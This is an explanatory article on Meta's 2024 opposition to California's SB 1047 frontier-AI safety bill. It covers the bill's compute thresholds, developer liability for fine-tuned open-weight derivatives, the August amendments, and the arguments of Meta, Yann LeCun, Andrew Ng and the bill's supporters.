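# Meta's opposition to SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill

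## What the bill required and why it mattered to Meta

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and held developers accountable to the state for failures. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Meta, which owns Facebook, was then the leading American company giving away its large AI models. It opposed the bill by letter and through lobbying, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, campaigned against it in public. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

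### Origins

Wiener outlined the idea in September 2023 in SB 294, an "intent bill", which states a law's aim before anyone has drafted its terms. He introduced the full bill on 7 February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), which heard it in April, listed three outside groups as its sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that in May 2023 published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

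The early text was broader than the version Meta later fought. In March it covered any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, however little computation its training used. A developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May with the benchmark clause still in it. On 5 June, when the bill was in the Assembly, Wiener cut that clause, added a minimum training cost and softened the standard of proof.

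### The June 2024 text

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered the bill on 18 June and proposed further amendments. Its analysis describes the bill's terms largely as they were when Meta wrote to oppose them.

The duties applied to a *covered model*, meaning one whose training both used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million in computing. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, and the total measures how much computing went into a model. *Fine-tuning* an existing covered model, which means training it further on new data, could also produce a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change both operation thresholds but not the $100 million floor.

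Fine-tuning usually takes far less than that. Unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified below the fine-tuning threshold were all *covered model derivatives*. The original developer stayed responsible for derivatives, and this rule was central to Meta's objections. In August, the California Legislature adjusted it by adding a $10 million cost floor for fine-tuning.

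*Critical harm* was the bill's term for the catastrophes it aimed to prevent:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
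- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

SB 1047 set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties." It excluded harms from information a model output if the public could already get that information elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and adopt a *safety and security protocol*, a written plan listing the tests it would run, the safeguards it would apply and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the bill, this did not require full or practical certainty. In August, lawmakers replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. The developer had to make a senior employee responsible for compliance and give the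 state a copy of the plan.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a *full shutdown*. Developers of open models had feared that this meant putting a switch in every copy, including copies on other people's machines. The committee narrowed the requirement to training runs, the covered model itself and derivatives that the developer controlled. Since unmodified copies counted as derivatives, the requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

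A second set of duties required the developer, before release, to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place and, as far as reasonably possible, make the model's actions traceable to it. From 2028 the developer would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it commercially. After release, the developer had to submit a yearly certification under penalty of perjury and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Other parts of the bill protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and planned a public cluster called CalCompute.

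The earlier text of the bill let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" for a model that lacked dangerous capabilities, but the developer had to make that judgement before training began. Business groups attacked this mechanism, and the California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22 because a developer has to train a model to test it. The committee responded by removing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would face the full set of duties.

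The state Attorney General would enforce the bill. Under the 5 June text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), a court could fine a developer up to 10 percent of the market price of the computing used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, the maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million. Meta expected capital spending of $37 billion to $40 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), so fines of this size hardly threatened it. The other remedies posed a larger risk. A court could award damages, including punitive damages, to people harmed by a violation, and could order a full shutdown. It could also order the developer to delete the model and its weights, though only in response to death, injury, loss of property or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines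 and deletion orders could not apply to violations before 2026. Wiener had also agreed to rework the enforcement section with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, so these terms could still change. Existing law stayed in force, including California's general rule that people are liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care.

### The supporters' case

Supporters stressed that the bill would affect few companies. Wiener told a committee hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, that it concerned "incredibly large and powerful models" that, as far as anyone knew, did not yet exist but soon would. Wiener also argued that the bill would place no new burdens on startups, in a statement quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Congress had passed no comparable law, and California was home to much of the industry.

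The bill's supporters could also point out that leading developers had already made voluntary commitments to test their models for safety, first to the White House and then at international summits in Britain and Seoul. The Assembly committee observed that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. The bill would therefore have required little new testing from a company that kept its promises, and any company that broke them would have shown why a law was needed. Because the commitments were voluntary, no one could enforce them if a company had a financial reason to break them. The committee opened its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

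The committee also used an argument about timing from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. AI capabilities move faster than legislatures and are hard to predict, and a model can spread quickly once it exists, so a government that waits for a catastrophe before writing rules will almost certainly write them too late. Supporters considered the bill's burden modest compared with that risk. Developers would not need a state licence, and the bill would block a release only where an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage remained.

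Meta was not among the bill's registered opponents on 18 June. Most were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The opponents argued that the state should regulate dangerous uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that vague duties with heavy penalties would drive up costs.

The argument that companies had already voluntarily committed to what the bill required was strongest on testing. It was weaker on the rule covering derivatives, because companies that promised to test a model before release had not promised to answer for what others later did with copies of it. This difference mattered most to companies such as Meta that released their models for others to download.

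### Open weights and Meta's reasons for them

A trained language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models on servers they controlled and sold access, with customers sending requests and receiving answers. This arrangement lets a company watch for abuse, close an account, fix a weakness or withdraw the model.

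Meta published the weights of its Llama models for download. Anyone with enough hardware can run, study and fine-tune such an *open-weight model*, or remove its safeguards. The developer can't see what users do with it and can't recall copies once they are downloaded. The Assembly committee said that independent experts can examine open models but bad actors can easily alter them, while closed models are harder to misuse but closed to outside scrutiny.

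Meta and most participants in the 2024 debate called these models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, had objected in July 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use, as reported in Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in an essay in July 2024, when the company released Llama 3.1. In a passage Fortune (2025) later quoted, he argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI to more people and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also wrote that AI would probably develop like free software, which programmers had built successfully by sharing their work, and that Meta had long published much of the software behind its own services.

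Other reasons had more to do with Meta's market position. Zuckerberg said a major reason he wanted open AI was Apple's control over what Meta could build on Apple's platform. After years under Apple's rules, Meta had reason to avoid depending on another company's platform. Industry analysts pointed to cloud computing, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can offer their AI models cheaply on their own cloud services. Meta has no cloud service, so it benefits when those companies host Llama for their customers.

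This doesn't make Meta's public argument insincere, but it shows how much the company's plans depended on open release. Zuckerberg wanted Llama to become the industry standard, and thought this required Meta's models to be open "generation after generation". A law could disrupt that plan by covering the next Llama model, even if it covered none of the existing ones.

### Where Llama stood against the threshold

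Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pre-training the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That was almost 50 times the computation used for the largest Llama 2. The figure matches a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word that the model reads as one unit. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

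| Model or legal threshold | Training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Llama 2 | about 8 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | about 6 × 10^24 | 6% |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | 10% |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| SB 1047, covered model | 10^26 | 100% |
| Llama 4, as planned in mid-2024 | almost 3.8 × 10^26 | almost 380% |

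The Llama 2 figure is estimated from the 50-fold comparison, and the Llama 3 70B figure from the rule of thumb. The last row is based on a forecast Zuckerberg gave investors that summer, reported by Fortune, that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times the computation of Llama 3. Meta had not yet trained Llama 4, but the model could fall well short of that forecast and still pass 10^26. Encode Justice expected any model of that size to cost at least $100 million. Llama 4 would therefore probably be a covered model, though no Llama that Meta had already released was one.

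The threshold was also closer than lawmakers had heard. The Assembly committee wrote in June that a covered model would take roughly ten times as much computing power as any model then in existence. Five weeks later, Meta released a model that would have needed less than three times as much computing power to reach the threshold. Other developers were the first to cross it, at least publicly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), posted in February, reported no known model above 10^26 operations. By April, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cited estimates that two publicly available models had exceeded that level, and projected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Wiener's description of a class of models about to appear proved right within a year.

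For a company that releases model weights, the fine-tuning threshold mattered as much as the main one. If Meta had released a covered successor to Llama 3.1 and another firm had modified it, responsibility would have passed to that firm only once it had used 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, nearly four-fifths of what Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. Very few organisations could afford that much computing power, so Meta would have remained responsible for almost every modified copy.

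## Meta's letter and the argument that liability would stop open release

In late June 2024, soon after the Assembly privacy committee's hearing, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter criticising SB 1047. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described it as Meta's first public stand against state AI regulation. Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's aim of safe development but had "significant concerns" about the bill.

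Sherman objected that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", since companies and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use for testing. Sherman also objected to its "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The San Francisco Chronicle, in a story republished as GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, explained that Meta did not want to be held responsible for how other people used its technology. Sherman argued that the bill would close off "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete", because many of them build on models they can download for free. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that Meta expected developers who feared liability for every use of their software to release less of it.

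Wiener replied the same day. "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing," he said. He added that he was grateful for feedback but that some in the tech sector opposed any AI regulation, "no matter how limited or narrow". Both of his statements about the bill were correct, but they didn't quite answer Sherman. The bill placed no duties on a startup that could never afford a $100 million training run, but Sherman was worried about startups that used Llama. A law can also discourage open release without banning it.

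### Tests without agreed standards

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* defended the bill but accepted part of the complaint about testing, acknowledging that dangerous abilities are hard to bring out in a test and that industry practice was still developing. Wiener answered that he was only asking the large developers to keep their promises to test. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told the Chronicle that Meta was "trying to avoid spending more time and money on testing".

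A company that makes a voluntary promise can decide for itself what counts as an adequate test, but under the legal duty in SB 1047 a court might decide, possibly after a disaster.

The legislature partly dealt with this in August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that went to Newsom, required developers to record their tests and results before release, but no longer required them to specify the tests before training. In judging a developer's conduct, a court could consider whether its safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models. Courts could make this comparison without waiting for official benchmarks, but it was awkward for Meta because its closest competitors could list safeguards, such as closing an abusive user's account, that Meta could not apply to downloaded copies.

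### The liability argument

The journalist Timothy B. Lee set out the fullest version of the case about open release in July, in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The argument has five steps:

1. The developer of a covered model is responsible for its derivatives too.
2. People who download the weights can use fine-tuning to remove the safeguards.
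3. The developer cannot recall the copies they have downloaded.
4. The developer may not release a model if it or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
5. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise the company to keep the weights private.

The bill's text supported the claim about derivatives. An earlier draft had exempted derivatives from most duties, so a developer could avoid those duties by copying its own model to different hardware and calling the copy a derivative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection closed this loophole in June by making developers responsible for both their models and the derivatives. Meta couldn't have used Llama's licence to pass on this liability, because the enrolled text voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to a product.

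Lawmakers also accepted that users could remove safeguards. They included this in their definition of "post-training modification" and required developers to explain how their tests accounted for it. Removing a model's refusals exposes what it can already do, but doesn't by itself teach it to design a pathogen. A developer could therefore strip the safeguards from its own model, test it, and release the weights if it offered no serious help towards a catastrophe. An earlier draft of the bill had described such tests, with outside experts modifying a model to demonstrate dangerous abilities. Meta could have used this approach while its models remained fairly weak, but it would have become much harder once they were capable of serious harm.

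Meta could not recall a model after releasing it openly, and the bill did not require it to. The bill did make the decision to release more consequential, since Meta would have had to make that judgement correctly beforehand.

The ban on release applied only to unreasonable risk, and the bill did not define "unreasonable." The test in the committee's June version was whether a model or derivative "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The enrolled text changed this to "will cause or materially enable," which is harder to show.

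The last step in the argument is a prediction about what lawyers would advise, which the bill's text can't settle. Lee reasoned that big companies are conservative, and that if one plausible reading of a law involves millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer will tell the client to play it safe. However, Wiener told the Chronicle that developers would probably be liable for catastrophic misuse under existing law. Meta had released Llama under that law, so SB 1047 would have had to add a substantial new risk to change its decision.

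SB 1047 did add some liability. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a company that carelessly enabled a catastrophe would already face ruinous lawsuits. The main differences under the bill, he wrote, were that the Attorney General would clearly have standing to sue and that courts would have the company's own safety plan and risk assessment as evidence. The state could also seek an injunction before anything went wrong. Meta's lawyers would have noticed these changes, but they were smaller than creating liability where none had existed.

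Both sides compared AI developers with carmakers. Banafa pointed out that a manufacturer pays when a defective car injures someone. Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill was like holding manufacturers liable "for every accident caused by a driver who's modified their car". Midha's comparison illustrates the problem of altered copies but exaggerates the bill's liability, which covered only catastrophic harms and required a failure by the developer.

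### How little fine-tuning it takes

A hypothetical model shows how much responsibility the fine-tuning threshold left with the original developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

Lee put the price of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in mid-2024, so this run would cost about $120 million and the bill would cover the model.

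Someone then downloads it and fine-tunes it on 200,000 tokens. That takes

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^5) = 1.2 × 10^18 operations.

The bill's threshold for a new covered model, 3 × 10^25 operations, is 25 million times the computing needed for this fine-tuning. At Lee's price, that computing would cost about $1.20, although renting suitable machines would cost more in practice. The original company would remain responsible for the altered copy. Responsibility would pass to the second party only if it fine-tuned the model on 5 trillion tokens, a quarter of the amount originally used to train it, at a cost of about $30 million.

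The Assembly committee estimated in its analysis that 100 fine-tuning examples would contain roughly 200,000 tokens. It chose that number of examples because OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100. The committee compared this with the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4, a figure from a leak that it warned might be unreliable. It wrote that the bill made the original developer responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model across this whole range of fine-tuning, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible."

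The committee admitted this in the same document that called the bill's requirements "not onerous", and the admission is better evidence for Meta's case than anything in the reported parts of Sherman's letter. But the bill required only "reasonable assurance", and Brookings listed the claim that developers had to "guarantee" safety among the common misrepresentations of the bill. Also, 200,000 tokens is roughly where behaviour starts to change. The committee did not know how much fine-tuning would make a safe model dangerous, and said this might become clearer with time.

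The bill would have let the state revise the threshold from 2027. A lower threshold would have relieved Meta, because responsibility would have passed sooner to the people who altered its models. It would also have imposed all the duties on smaller companies, including some of the startups Meta said it wanted to protect.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, about an earlier round of changes, Mowshowitz argued that ending the original developer's responsibility at the first bit of fine-tuning would amount to having no rules for open models. A developer could add safeguards that were trivial to undo, then disclaim responsibility for whatever happened after someone undid them. This is a strong reason for some rule on derivatives, but it doesn't show that the threshold should have been 3 × 10^25 operations.

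### What the amendments changed

The Assembly amended the bill on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). Nathan Calvin explained the main August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which he wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

The shutdown objection was the easiest to meet. The June version already excluded derivatives outside the developer's control, but it listed "a covered model" without that limit. The enrolled text changed this to "a covered model controlled by a developer", so Meta would have needed to be able to shut down its own copies but not anyone else's. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, considered this a special exemption for open models and worried that nobody would be able to shut them down in an emergency.

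Under the new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, anyone who spent less than that on computing to modify a covered model would have no duties as a developer, and no agency could lower the figure. This answered the fear that the state would someday regulate small companies for adapting Llama, but it did not relieve Meta of responsibility for their versions and could even have increased it. At mid-2024 prices, reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so the dollar threshold would have made no difference at first. Once the price of computing had fallen by more than two-thirds, a company could pass the operations threshold for less than $10 million and still not become responsible for the model.

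The wording of this amendment was ambiguous. The enrolled definition of a derivative covered a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this excluded copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, which were the ones Meta worried about most. But the cost clause might have described the price of the full 3 × 10^25 operations, in which case the cheaper copies still counted. Mowshowitz read the bill as keeping the original developer responsible for them, and the purpose of the rule favours that reading. A company planning a release could hardly have relied on the literal one.

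"Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout the bill. Calvin explained reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The change shifted the focus from the result to Meta's conduct. If a user fine-tuned a Llama model into something dangerous, Meta could defend itself by showing that it had tested competently for that possibility, even if the tests had missed it.

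The phrase "materially enable" further limited developers' responsibility. In Calvin's example, a criminal modifies a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because its model made no real difference. The bill also excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. These changes addressed the complaint that Meta would be liable for every misuse of Llama, but they did not protect developers in the case that most concerned the bill's sponsors, where an attacker succeeds because a powerful model is available to download.

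One August amendment made the bill stricter for developers. The June text excluded harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The final version excluded these harms only if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information from a source other than a covered model. Calvin said the bill would therefore apply to a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon, even though each paper was public.

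Lawmakers also removed the explicit references to deletion and shutdown as court remedies, and limited developers' fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could still issue injunctions and grant any other relief they considered appropriate. Together, the amendments removed the least workable demands on open developers and lowered the standard they had to meet. Meta's basic objection still applied, because the company would have remained responsible for most modified copies of a covered Llama model.

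### Whether benefits could count

Lee's remaining worry was about useful models that someone misuses. A truck can carry a bomb, he wrote, but it would be crazy to ban trucks because their makers can't certify that nobody will use one that way. A future Llama model might help someone carry out a cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage, but also help thousands of companies find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If the state sued, Meta could try to argue that the benefits made the risk reasonable, but Lee thought it hard to predict whether a court would agree.

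He wrote before the August amendments, which made his reading somewhat less likely. The term "reasonable care" brought the bill closer to American negligence law, in which courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable partly by the value of the activity that creates it. Calvin had also told the Chronicle that a company should take responsibility if it imposed a severe risk on the public "without good justification", which suggests that a good justification would matter. But the four considerations that the enrolled text listed for judging reasonable care all concerned the developer's safety protocol and risk management, and none mentioned a model's benefits. The list was not exclusive, so Meta could have raised those benefits, but it would have had no precedent to rely on.

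Mowshowitz replied to Lee, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." On this view, if Meta could not say with reasonable confidence that a model and its cheap modifications would not help cause mass casualties, publishing the weights would be reckless, and the law would be working as intended by stopping the release.

Lee accepted this reasoning for existential risks but doubted it for ordinary ones. He traced the disagreement to the bill's sponsors. Dan Hendrycks, who headed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, estimated an 80 percent chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years. Someone who agrees with Hendrycks will accept losing some useful open models, but someone who expects future models to resemble other general-purpose technologies will see a divided market, with the strongest models available only from companies that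 keep them private and much weaker ones free to download.

Mowshowitz's reply also depends on companies reading the law accurately. Lee argued that cautious lawyers could block even a safe release if they couldn't tell how a court would rule, and someone who shares Hendrycks's fears can accept that point. The amendments reduced the uncertainty, but only experience with the law, and probably a court case or two, could have shown how much remained.

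Other organisations shared Meta's concern for open models. On 8 August Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with the open-model research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, whose site hosts models for download. Mozilla described open source as one of the clearest ways to reduce the risks of AI. None of the three was competing with OpenAI and Google on Meta's scale, so their opposition is harder to attribute to a commercial strategy like Meta's.

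### Testing the prediction

The best evidence at the time that regulation could affect Meta's releases came from Europe. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote in an August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that companies might not release models in California. She argued that this was "not entirely speculative" because Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal systems, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. The decision shows that Meta was willing to withhold a model from a large market. It is weaker evidence about SB 1047, which applied to any company doing business in California and would have been much harder for Meta to avoid by withholding models from one region.

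Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who cofounded the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models already came from China, according to a ranking method he had helped devise. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen still overtook American ones during 2025. If Newsom had signed it, many people would have blamed the law for that shift.

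Because SB 1047 never took effect, Meta's choices after 2024 are also difficult to use as a test of this argument. Publishing a model's weights shows only that Meta will do so without the bill's liability rules, as it had already been doing. If Meta keeps a model private, it must have another reason, perhaps the cost of training or competition.

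## Yann LeCun's public campaign

LeCun argued against the bill publicly on X, formerly Twitter, and was blunter than Sherman had been in Meta's letter to Wiener. He was also a professor at New York University and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio both supported SB 1047.

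### June to September 2024

In June, LeCun asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", in a post that the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024). He also argued that without open models, academics could not study large models and AI start-ups would have nothing to build on. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he wrote.

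On 12 July LeCun published a post recommending an argument by Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The post called the bill "ignominious" and predicted that it would "essentially kill open source AI" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). The argument was probably a letter that Ng had just published in his newsletter.

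Some reports of LeCun's posts were wrong. Creati.ai's *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"* (2024) said that he had exposed Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology writer, as the bill's author, but Wiener wrote it.

On 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Two days later, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. By the middle of the month he had also signed *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom to veto it. After the veto, Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) listed LeCun among the people who had been "instrumental in defeating the bill".

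LeCun signed the petition as a New York University professor and did not mention Meta. The company was more restrained in public and declined to comment for an NZ Herald story that named LeCun among the bill's opponents. But LeCun and Meta largely agreed on the substance, and Sherman had made the same argument about start-ups in his letter.

LeCun's remark that Meta would be fine made his argument sound disinterested. Meta could have survived keeping its models private, but it had a good deal to lose, because Zuckerberg's plans for Llama depended on open release.

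### Whether to regulate models or their uses

Ng's first objection was that SB 1047 regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a newsletter piece of 5 June 2024, Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine, an electric car or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for any harm people did with their motors, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, which would stop the production of blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. Ng argued that an inspector can judge whether a blender is safe, but not from its motor alone.

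This reasoning suits many of the harms AI can cause. For example, the safety of a diagnostic system depends heavily on how a hospital uses it, and a law on medical AI can set rules for that. Ng also wanted lawmakers to ban non-consensual deepfake pornography. Wiener replied, in an interview for Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024), that "you can't do everything in one bill" and that other bills before the legislature already dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination.

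The comparison is weaker for the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed. A motor can only move a bomb, and someone still has to design the weapon. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would supply the expertise that amateurs often lack. Anyone who downloaded such a model could use it directly, so there might be no commercial application for a regulator to inspect. Criminal law would apply to the user, but mostly after the attack. A thief could also steal the weights before the developer had released any product. American law already controls some dangerous things regardless of their intended use. For example, laboratories need government approval to hold the most dangerous pathogens.

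Bengio's *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an opinion article that Wiener's office helped place, added that open release is irreversible. Bengio pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms prohibited this, but the model was already public and "we can never go back". He wanted how to balance the risks and benefits of advanced open models to be decided democratically, not by whichever company was "most reckless or overconfident".

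Ng had acknowledged that nobody knew how to stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards out of an open model, and concluded that the bill demanded the impossible. But a developer could still have tested the model without its safeguards before releasing it.

Ng's comparison, like Midha's comparison with modified cars, exaggerated the liability the bill would create. Wiener understated it. In a public letter that Goldman quoted, he insisted that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill's text at the time also let the state sue over an imminent threat.

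### Whether the bill would "kill open source AI"

LeCun's July post asserted that the bill would kill open source without explaining how. Ng's newsletter letter, published in *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance* (2024), gave an explanation based on legal uncertainty:

- Developers would have to describe, under penalty of perjury, the critical harms their models might cause, although leading researchers disagreed about what those were.
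- A jury might decide years later, when opinions about AI had changed, that a developer's safeguards had not been reasonable.
- The new Frontier Model Division could charge fees and change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, which would make it a target for lobbyists.
- Open-source teams with no revenue could not afford the lawyers, auditors and lobbyists that large companies could.

The perjury objection was weaker than it sounded, because perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, and an honest mistake about a model's risks would not qualify. Lawmakers removed the perjury penalty in August anyway, along with the Frontier Model Division, but kept a board to set some of the rules. Ng's worry about juries still applied after the amendments, because courts judge "reasonable care" after the fact.

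Taken literally, LeCun's last point was false, given the bill's scope. Few teams without revenue could spend $10 million on fine-tuning, the lower of the two cost thresholds that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed for the final version. No open model then available was large enough to qualify, and a university laboratory or small company that released its own model would have had no obligations under the bill. As computing became cheaper, developers could also have trained better models each year without reaching the $100 million threshold for training.

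A narrower version of this argument deserves more weight. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in a message attached to the *Open Letter* that open-source developers rely on models trained by big organisations, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to publish weights. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers train models too. If one of them built a covered model, it would face the same duties as Meta with a much smaller legal budget. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* predicted more modestly that organisations would become "even more wary" of releasing weights.

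That prediction is plausible, but it depends on the rule that made a developer answer for modified copies. Even if Meta had kept its largest models private, start-ups could still have used earlier versions of Llama, new models below the threshold and foreign open models, or paid for access to closed ones. Having worse or more expensive options would have hurt AI start-ups, but it would have fallen far short of destroying them. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* mocked the more extreme claims on Twitter that the bill would ban open-source AI, all AI or "all technology more complicated than a toaster".

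### The employees' letter and LeCun's reply

The letter that provoked LeCun in September came from people inside the industry. The signers believed the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They also thought companies could feasibly test for these dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. Hinton signed, as did Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people.

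Axios reported around 120 signers. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 and repeated the San Francisco Standard's breakdown of those then working for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

VentureBeat reported that LeCun blamed the supporters' views on inexperience, on "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and on "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". Some of this could have been true of some signers, since people who work at a leading laboratory may well overrate what it is about to achieve. But it did not fit Hinton, who had as much experience as LeCun and had left Google the year before. The 37 signers at companies opposing the bill were also publicly contradicting their employers, so excessive faith in those employers is an unlikely reason for them to have signed.

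The disagreement was about models that did not yet exist, so the evidence available in 2024 could not settle it. In August, Hinton and Bengio had written to California's leaders with Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". In a passage Lovely quoted, they wrote that severe risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". LeCun thought such fears were premature and could damage open research.

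LeCun had long argued that language models alone would never reach human-level intelligence. Someone could agree with him and still support SB 1047, since a model does not need to match people at everything to help an attacker shut down a power grid. His scepticism was most relevant to fears of human extinction, but Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors told Lovely that they were much more concerned about catastrophes like an attack on the grid.

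### Where AI scientists stood

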